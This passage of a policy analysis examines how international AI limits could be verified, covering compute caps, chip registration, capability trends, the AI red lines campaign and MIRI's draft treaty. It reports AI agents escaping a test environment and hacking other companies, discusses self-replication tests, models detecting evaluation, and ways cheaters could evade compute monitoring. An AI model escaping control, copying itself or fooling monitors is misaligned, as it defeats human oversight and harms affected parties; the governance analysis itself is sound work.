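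Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it. If people decide independently, the chance that a project with 500 insiders stays secret is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

while a project with 30 insiders has about a 74% chance. Real employees influence each other, and a government can choose loyal people or threaten their families. Still, the calculation suggests that whistleblowers are more useful against large projects, which satellites are also better at finding.

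Checking a finished training run is more technical. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data. Inspectors pick a few intervals at random, repeat that part of the training on a computer they trust and check whether the result matches. They also use power meters or similar sensors to estimate how much computing the whole data centre did, in case the developer left another run out of the records. Alternatively, they could attach devices that copy the traffic between chips, then compare that traffic with the declared work. A major advantage of some of these devices is that engineers could add them to existing data centres. But both sides would have to trust the equipment, and researchers still have to find ways to detect code and data designed to fool the check.

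Chips with the right security features could produce a signed record of every job they run. Secure boot lets a chip start only if its basic software carries an approved digital signature, and that software could then sign the records. Another feature, confidential computing, lets a program use two parties' secret data without showing either party the other's data. An inspector could run a secret test on a secret model and learn only whether the model passed. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has piloted confidential evaluations of this kind with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

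These features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. In 2024 researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technologies. Engineers can rarely repair a hardware flaw once the chip has left the factory, so governments might have to replace millions of chips. Baker and colleagues think this may be feasible in the longer term, after states have started with simpler methods.

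### One training run in chips and days

Suppose that an agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it achieves perhaps 40% of that in a long run because it often has to wait for data. In a day it does

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

so the run takes about 29,000 chip-days. That is 29 days on 1,000 chips, or five years on 16.

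A limit on training requires a limit on unregistered chips. If anyone may keep 16 unregistered chips, a cheater using only those will take five years to reach the training cap, and the model will probably be out of date by then. With an allowance of 1,000 chips, the same cheater could finish in a month without breaking the registration rule. One of the draft treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets both limits, banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100s. A cheater might still link sixty 16-chip clusters over the internet, although the slow connections would waste some of their capacity.

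The same arithmetic shows which caps satellites could help enforce. The smallest hidden site they can reliably find has about 10,000 chips. Such a site would need almost eight years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the ceiling in two other drafts, but less than three days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The stricter cap is therefore much harder to check, though it offers more protection if everybody obeys it.

Declared data centres raise a similar problem. A site with 10,000 chips can do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors can estimate that total only to within 5%, the uncertainty is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than an entire prohibited run could use. To enforce a low cap at a large site, inspectors need very precise measurements or a way to see what the chips are computing.

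Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap every year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If that continues, the effect on the invented agreement is:

| Years after signing | Compute for what first took 10²⁴ FLOP | Time on 16 chips |
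|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 21 months |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 7 months |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²² FLOP | 11 weeks |

To keep the original restriction for three years, the parties would have to divide both the cap and the chip allowance by about 23. The allowance would then be less than one chip, which no inspectorate could enforce. A compute cap can therefore protect temporarily, but probably not permanently.

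The parties could try to slow this down by also restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests, for example, that inspectors could search training data for AI-written text if an agreement limited its use. But such checks work only on monitored chips, so they can't rule out research in a secret data centre. Progress might slow anyway if researchers could no longer run large experiments, since the estimate of eight months comes from a period when they could.

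### How fast capability is growing

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter measure, which requires an 80% success rate.

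The readiness ratings for the verification tools don't translate into dates, so comparing them with this pace takes an assumption about how long each would need. If these rates of growth continued, the length of task that AI could handle would grow by these factors while governments prepared a tool:

| Doubling time | One year of preparation | Two years of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 | 13 |
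| 4.2 months | 7 | 52 |
| 89 days | 17 | 295 |

These figures are rough. METR's tasks are mainly about software and have clear criteria for success, which much real work lacks. A correction in March 2026 lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that range. A model that can handle tasks ten times longer also isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous.

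In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. Because of the 16-hour limit, METR's published measurements could neither confirm nor refute this. Anthropic can observe the speed of its own research, but it sells the models and has an interest in making them sound powerful.

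Even the slowest of the three rates is a serious argument against waiting for perfect verification. New chips usually take several years to design and mass-produce, and companies would keep using the old ones. If governments waited until every data centre had secure chips before agreeing on any limit, AI would change enormously in the meantime.

A government that signed a strict cap on compute now would have to trust its rivals about any site too small for satellites to find. A possible compromise is to follow the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which covered only the tests that each side could detect from outside. An AI agreement could start with a high cap, which governments could police fairly well with satellites, sales records and inspections, and lower it as these tools improved. However, dangerous models may soon need much less compute than the cap allows.

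### Building the tools before choosing the limits

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

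Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the open letter's signatories included senior executives. The blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking governments to prepare for future coordination, not to slow development immediately. Someone could therefore sign without agreeing on when or how much to slow down.

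In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote that the letter assumes companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this is dangerous, and that the ability to slow it down is a good response. They weren't certain about these assumptions, but still favoured preparing now with measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. This is probably the best argument for building the tools first, since a government without them may be unable to slow down safely in an emergency, and having them doesn't commit it to using them.

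Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and take the difficulty of verification seriously. He added that the steps didn't have to happen strictly in order.

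Amodei outlined four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had started work with Anthropic. He also proposed laws that would require such evaluators and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

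Critics disagreed with Amodei about who should do the checking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect its lead. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed how heavily the plan depended on METR and whether any of it could last without legislation. Amodei's November proposal partly meets this objection, because a law would stop companies from dismissing inconvenient evaluators.

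Measuring the pace of development is harder. Amodei cited the SALT agreements as a model for a speed limit, but The New Indian Express replied that satellites could count missiles, while nothing can measure a rate of self-improvement. From outside, a data centre training its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who took part in the ChinaTalk discussion, similarly said that nobody can measure the frontier. Researchers who want a ban also face this problem. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* proposes a treaty but acknowledges that benign AI work is difficult to distinguish from dangerous work. Embedded evaluators would see more than satellites, but they would still need an agreed definition of progress before they could say that a company was going too fast.

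Others thought the plan asked for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi called the standard Anthropic holds up to the industry "woefully inadequate" and objected that the company was racing to build superintelligence at the same time. If he is right about the danger, evaluators who confirm that a company follows its own safety rules would mostly be confirming that it follows inadequate rules.

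The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, showed little enthusiasm. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, wrote that Trump had rejected a slowdown, and quoted China's Global Times as calling the plan an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Amodei had given that accusation some support by also wanting to keep advanced chips out of China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends using export enforcement to test methods for later international agreements, which faces the same difficulty. The engineering experience would be useful, but Beijing may distrust a location check that Washington first used to deny it chips.

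It is also hard to build verification tools without knowing which limit they must verify. Satellites and sales records may be enough for a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, but a ceiling of 10²⁴ would require inspectors to find very small sites, and a limit on self-improvement would require evaluators inside the companies. Baker and colleagues offer a partial answer, arguing that most rules require inspectors to identify the models, data and code that a developer used. Governments could therefore fund much of the work before choosing a limit.

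Governments could also set a deadline for finishing the verification tools. The employees' request didn't include one, and without a deadline governments can cite the lack of tools for years as a reason not to discuss limits. The United States and China could, for example, each promise to open one data centre to a trial inspection by the end of 2027. Neither would have to accept a cap in advance, and both would know by that date whether the inspections had taken place.

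## The call for AI red lines by the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure that these are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The AI company employees who asked for verification tools in July 2026 named no deadline.

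Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 300 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, also signed, although the red lines would restrict his company's models.

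### A date without a list

The campaign gives ten examples of possible red lines. Six would restrict what people do with AI, such as mass surveillance or passing off a machine as a human. The other four would restrict the systems themselves, for example by banning any that people cannot shut down immediately. The campaign endorses none of them because it wants scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions together.

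Leaving the list open made it easier to collect signatures. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models, could sign the same text as Pachocki. However, a signature doesn't show which red lines the signatory would accept.

The UN's attempt to ban human cloning shows how disagreement over what to put on the list can block a treaty even on a point that nearly all governments accept. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies, a practice that hardly any government defended. The United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research. Countries that allowed such research refused, so no treaty was adopted. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, and 71 countries voted against it or abstained. The AI campaign cites that declaration as a precedent.

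The campaigners chose 2026 because they expected governments to be less able to act later. They cited a 2024 Google DeepMind safety evaluation, which reported expert forecasts of when AI might be able to copy itself across the internet. The earliest forecasts were for late 2025, and the median was 2027. If that median was right, an agreement at the end of 2026 had a little under a 50% chance of coming too late.

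Supporters also differ in how they describe the agreement they want. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, calls it a "political agreement". The call says "international agreement" without specifying the legal form. Its demand for enforcement fits a binding treaty better. The campaign says any treaty should include a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent oversight body.

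The campaign wanted rules in operation by the end of 2026, but even if its plan had succeeded, governments would only have been starting to negotiate by then. It hoped that the General Assembly would invite states to negotiate, or that a group of willing governments would launch treaty talks. Guterres's missed target for autonomous weapons had a similar ambiguity.

### Self-replication

The best-known definitions of AI red lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, proposes five. They cover self-replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these.

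The first red line rules out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. According to the OECD post, copying is easier to define than power-seeking because it is an identifiable act. A system that gathers computing power for a harmless task can look much like one seeking power for itself.

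Self-improvement is harder to define. A human has clearly approved and assisted if AI helps to build its successor and an engineer reviews every change, and clearly has not if a system starts training its successor without anyone knowing. It is less clear what counts when an engineer approves a plan and leaves the system to carry it out. The OECD post suggests starting with clear cases on each side and then narrowing the grey area through case studies. This seems sensible, although governments would have to keep doing it as working methods changed.

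Testing is possible but one-sided. Testers could put a model in a sealed network with access to its own parameters and a spare computer, then see whether it copies itself and starts the copy. If it does, they have their answer. If it doesn't, they know much less. A model that copied itself in 0.3% of such situations would have a

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

chance of getting through 1,000 independent tests without doing so once. In a million similar situations outside the laboratory, it would make about 3,000 copies.

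Even this is optimistic, because it treats failures as random. Hostile users search for instructions that get round a model's safeguards, and some models can detect when someone is testing them. The OECD post concludes that developers of today's language models probably can't prove that their systems will stay within a red line. It argues that regulators should demand proof anyway, as they do from the operators of nuclear power plants. IDAIS also puts the burden of proof on developers.

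Applied strictly, that standard would keep many current models off the market. That might be the right policy, but it would be much closer to a halt than the phrase "red line" suggests, and a government should know this before it signs. A looser standard could count the security around a model as part of the system, so a developer would comply by restricting access to the parameters and monitoring every attempt to move them.

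Checking compliance across borders is even harder, because a model is a set of files and satellites can't detect someone copying them. Foreign inspectors would need the developer's records or to be stationed inside the company. An escaped copy might eventually be detected through its use of other people's computers, but by then the system would already have crossed the red line.

The Beijing statement proposes a less intrusive arrangement. Each government would register models and training runs above a certain size and adopt common rules, and international auditors would check whether those rules met the standard. Countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. Because the auditors would check regulators rather than individual models, they could do much of their work without seeing companies' secrets, but they would depend on each regulator's honesty.

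### AI control of nuclear weapons

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests a red line on nuclear weapons, which the Beijing statement lacks. It would prohibit governments from delegating launch authority or "critical command-and-control decisions" to AI. The call points out that the United States and China already accept the principle, since their presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

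Launch authority is fairly easy to define, because either a person or a machine gives the order. The other half of the wording is less clear. An AI system might predict from satellite data that missiles will land in twelve minutes and recommend a response. A president with five minutes to accept or reject that advice is formally in control, but may have no way to question it.

Laboratory tests can't verify compliance with this rule, because it concerns how a government organises its nuclear command system, not what a model can do. No nuclear power would let foreigners examine that system, because they might learn how to disable it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Western analysts first described it publicly in 1993. According to most accounts, a few officers in a bunker would still have made the final decision,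 but no foreign inspector could have confirmed that they were there.

An unverifiable promise may still be worth having in this case. Leaders rarely want to give up the power to decide on nuclear war, and a rival that secretly did so would endanger itself along with everyone else. The Kennedy administration reasoned similarly about the 1963 test ban. But leaders are tempted to give up that power mainly when they fear a surprise attack, which is why Moscow built Perimeter, and an unverified promise would do little to reduce that fear.

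A government may accept a red line but still refuse to endorse it in a particular document, as the United States did when it voted against the 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command.

### What governments did before the deadline

The campaign published a series of steps leading up to the end of 2026. Governments acted at most of these steps, but did much less than the campaign had hoped.

| What the campaign proposed | What happened |
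|---|---|
| A group of willing countries promotes red lines | Finland and Norway led a call for human control of AI; 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by November 2026 |
| The UN's scientific panel describes red lines that states could verify | Its preliminary report of July 2026 stressed the need for guardrails |
| The Delhi summit of February 2026 endorses the first red lines | 88 countries and organisations endorsed seven principles and some voluntary measures |
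| The UN dialogue of July 2026 defines a set of red lines | Guterres announced initiatives on child safety, capacity-building, funding and environmental transparency |
| By the end of 2026, the General Assembly invites treaty talks or a coalition launches them | The Bridgetown summit issued a call for discussions on a framework that is not a treaty |

The UN General Assembly created two new bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, partly because earlier efforts had left out so many countries. The United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025) reported that 118 countries had taken no part in any of the prominent efforts. According to Berliner Zeitung, the first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion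 on AI before.

In June the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's preliminary report, which presented evidence of human rights violations and growing harm to women and children. But the panel only advises governments and can't make rules for them.

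In Delhi, governments moved away from prohibitions. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* reports that the declaration recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" and proposed a shared library of technical tools that countries could choose to use.

The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, predates the campaign. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members, so no single country can block it as India could block the test ban. The convention only requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, although the OECD post says it includes such a moratorium.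 It also exempts national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A government can therefore join without accepting any specific red line.

The UN General Assembly met in September 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. Aguirre (2026) reported in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that 22 countries adopted the Finnish and Norwegian declaration on 21 September. The next day Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, which ruled out American support for a binding agreement on red lines by December.

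French President Emmanuel Macron has tried to involve companies as well. In a video message in November, he said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX. He wanted governments to make acceptance of its principles a condition of access to their markets.

### What Guterres asked for in Barbados

Reports of the Bridgetown summit on 23 November differ on what Guterres asked states to do and by when. The Brussels Times wrote that he asked them to establish a framework "by next year", while according to other reports he asked them to begin discussions.

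In his address to the summit, he called on states "to develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, according to Arab News. At the closing press conference the same day, he said that the summit was calling on them "to begin discussions" on one, according to dpa-AFX. The two statements are compatible if he wants states to start now and finish by November 2027. But a government that prefers to do less can quote the second statement and say it has complied after attending a meeting.

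The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that lack expertise, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that governments should also share information about serious incidents and near misses. Many can't yet do so: low-income countries have six incident response teams between them, compared with 500 in high-income countries, Gill said in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

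As described, the framework would not prohibit anything. Gill said it was neither a treaty nor a regulation, and the summit left out military AI. The framework is therefore closer to the step-by-step approach than to the red lines campaign, though it contains no schedule of steps. Comparable tests and incident reports would help anyone who later wanted to enforce a red line.

Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, eleven months before his deadline. He said he would press the matter on his successor, whom states had not yet chosen.

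### Was the date worth setting?

A sceptic can make much of the case against the campaign from its supporters' own documents. The red lines are vague on important points. The Beijing statement rules out AI that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026, but nobody can say whether they crossed this line, because the statement gives no amount. Enforcement depends on an inspectorate that doesn't exist and on proofs that developers can't supply. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* describes international regulation as looking like a "pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

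Missing the date would also weaken later deadlines, because governments that let one pass without consequences have less reason to take the next one seriously. Guterres set his new target two days after the autonomous weapons conference missed his old one.

Campaigners reply that a date gives people something to organise around even if they miss it. In its first six months, the campaign held six workshops in five countries and involved diplomats from more than twenty. It says that participants at every workshop independently raised the same six kinds of risk, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. That would be a useful start on a list of red lines, although people who attend these workshops already tend to think red lines are needed.

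It is much less clear that the deadline got governments involved. At the General Assembly of 2026, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches, compared with about 50 a year earlier. Gill attributed the rising concern to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites. The Finnish and Norwegian declaration also came after those incidents. The incidents probably did more than the deadline to involve governments, though a campaign with proposals ready can make good use of such a moment.

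The landmine negotiators met an equally short deadline, but the AI campaign had neither a host government like Canada nor a draft text. Its deadline might have been more effective if it had applied to something a few willing countries could finish by themselves, such as defining self-replication and agreeing how to test for it.

There is little evidence that the campaign's push for binding rules delayed smaller measures. Governments accepted voluntary measures in Delhi while the campaign was asking for enforceable rules. But the Bridgetown organisers took care to say that they weren't proposing a treaty, which suggests they thought the word would lose them support.

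### Middle powers and the Geneva summit of 2027

With the US government opposed, some supporters of red lines have turned to countries that don't lead in AI but buy a lot of it. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union. They want these countries to open their combined markets only to companies that accept independent audits and safety tests before release. The countries could also share laboratories and a system for reporting incidents.

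The idea resembles Macron's proposal and the Beijing statement's plan for market access. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to immediately exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements instead of waiting for a treaty. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said her government should be able to switch off any AI it buys, as a condition of the sale.

This kind of pressure depends heavily on how much of a developer's revenue comes from the countries applying it. A developer that would lose 5% of its revenue by complying would leave a country that provides 1%, but would comply to keep access to a group of countries that provides 30%. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty worked in a similar way.

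But people can do without a refrigerant that has a substitute, while a country that excludes the leading AI models may put its own companies at a disadvantage. Each member of the group would be tempted to make a separate deal. The American government could threaten tariffs on behalf of its companies. Market rules also don't directly control models that anyone can download or that developers use only internally, where self-improvement would probably begin.

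LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to agree on red lines in time for the AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027. The second UN dialogue takes place in New York a month earlier, and the G20, a group of large economies, meets in Manchester in December, after Guterres's one-year deadline. Geneva is therefore the last of the big meetings Gill listed at which governments could finish an agreement before that deadline. Most of them would need to agree on a text before arriving, since a summit lasting a few days leaves little time to write one.

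## Draft treaties to halt or limit the most powerful AI

The red lines campaign asked governments for an agreement without proposing a text, but other groups have drafted whole treaties. One draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains fifteen articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. The researchers describe the text as illustrative and its numbers as guesses.

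The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, and most of its articles deal with training runs, chips and research.

The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other powerful states. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

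### Limits on training, chips and research

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No permission or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the run beforehand, use only listed techniques, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Total ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Total ban |

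The commentary on this article contradicts it by describing the middle band as needing "reporting but not approval". Under the article itself, either government could stop a medium-sized run in any member country by withholding its signature.

The cap is below what some developers had already used. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it. The technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. Its director could also change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

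People could keep running existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the cap by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues judged at the time that running them would do little to bring superintelligence closer. But if Amodei is right that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, a halt on training would still leave companies with powerful research tools. Inspectors would then have to check what people were using the models for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than detecting a new training run.

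Members would also have to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to a declared site. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 chips would need two years to reach the training cap. The earlier estimate of five years assumed slower, more precise calculations.

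Each member would have 120 days from entry into force to find, list and move its chips. This deadline makes the agreement date-bound in the sense used here. However, the search would take longer on the timeline projected in the paper's appendix. Authorities would find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. A government could therefore keep to that timeline and still be in breach from day 121. A separate deadline for each size would avoid this, but Scher and colleagues warn that it might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

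The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would soon make a fixed cap useless. The restrictions cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, approaches other than machine learning, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body had banned. Research on applications such as drug discovery would remain legal.

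Scher and colleagues point to American law, which since 1946 has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret even when a private person discovers it. Courts have never settled whether this is compatible with free speech. AI research would be harder to contain, since much of it is already public. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they live and work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, which makes such monitoring conceivable. But they acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on a different kind of AI.

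### Inspections, attacks and withdrawal

Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

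The veto is a serious weakness in an agreement meant mainly to reassure two rivals about each other, although using it would certainly make the other side suspicious. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to rely heavily on their own intelligence services as well.

If a member suspects a violation, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, require the state to give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take what the draft calls "protective actions" without the council's permission. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The council would review the action afterwards, though the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

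Baruch wanted to abolish the veto over punishment. The MIRI draft keeps a veto in the council but allows each government to act alone, including by force. Members would agree in advance not to retaliate. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not annex territory or try to change the regime.

The precedents in the paper include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. They show that governments sometimes attack another country's nuclear programme, but not that doing so is lawful. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how long before an attack a state may strike. A treaty also can't take away the rights of a country that never joined it. And if the violator had nuclear weapons, few governments would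 want to depend on its promise not to retaliate.

Explicit rules have some advantages. A government considering a secret project would know what it was risking, and an attacker would have to justify its attack under a written standard.

The agreement would have no expiry date. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. It would still be exposed to attack after it left. These terms are meant to prevent a repeat of what happened when North Korea left the NPT and then built nuclear weapons. They may also discourage governments from joining, and a government that planned to cheat would have little reason to give notice.

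Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as several years of success in solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and a scientific consensus that the methods work. The halt would therefore have no fixed end date. Because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely.

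None of the fifteen articles specifies how many states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. This is a large omission given the test ban's experience with requiring ratification by 44 listed countries, though a treaty built around two governments would presumably need both to ratify.

### The six stages

Appendix C of the paper describes one possible path to the full agreement but sets no dates or formal conditions for moving from one stage to the next. Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues say only that governments could take more substantial steps as political will grows. The last column below is therefore an inference from what each stage contains.

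| Stage | What governments would do | What would probably have to be true first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The American and Chinese leaders rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use it in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; both countries track chips and fund research on verification | Both leaders see some benefit in a joint declaration |
| 2. Transparency | Officials open secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on important AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance | Each government knows what its own companies are doing, and the two agree on what counts as large |
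| 3. Commitments and tests | They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used | The reports roughly match what each side's intelligence services can see |
| 4. Full agreement | The limits on training, chips and research take effect | The tests worked, and both governments fear superintelligence enough to stop |
| 5. Preparation | Countries work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and concentration of power | The halt is holding |
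| 6. Superintelligence | They develop it with the safeguards from stage five | There is wide agreement that those safeguards work |

The first three stages would give the two governments useful practice, but they contain no limit on training. The summary of stage three mentions "verified limitations", yet its list of actions includes only negotiations, tests and general commitments. All the restrictions begin at stage four, when a government would have to go from announcing its largest training runs to banning them, along with much of its AI research.

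In the earlier example of a pilot before a full deal, good behaviour in the first three stages would reveal little about a rival's intentions if the rival had not yet given up anything valuable. An intermediate limit would be more informative. The two countries might try a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP for a year, which would be easier to verify than one of 10²⁴ and would require them to give up much less.

### The footnote against smaller steps

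The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It covers the same fifteen subjects and has the same training limits, 16-chip rule and 120-day period. Its first footnote acknowledges that governments might prefer smaller steps that keep open the option of shutting down AI research later. It advises against this, arguing that the situation is already "clearly out-of-hand" and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

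The two texts therefore differ on what should happen before a treaty. The website recommends going straight to the halt, while Scher and colleagues offer a staged plan and point out that arms control has usually developed in stages. Once either treaty was in force, the main duties would apply on the same timetable. The footnote also mentions that MIRI's technical governance team, which includes Scher and colleagues, was working on proposals for governments that wanted smaller steps. Appendix C can be read as one of those proposals.

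Smaller steps delay a halt only if governments would otherwise agree to one. Both texts date from 2025, when Scher and colleagues saw no political will for a halt, so opening a secure channel then would not have delayed one. The footnote is more persuasive in a crisis. If an AI disaster suddenly convinced both presidents to stop, officials who insisted on a year of confidential reports first might waste the opportunity. The stages would do less harm if governments treated them as preparations they could cut short.

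The two drafts also distribute power differently:

| | Scher and colleagues | The book's website |
|---|---|---|
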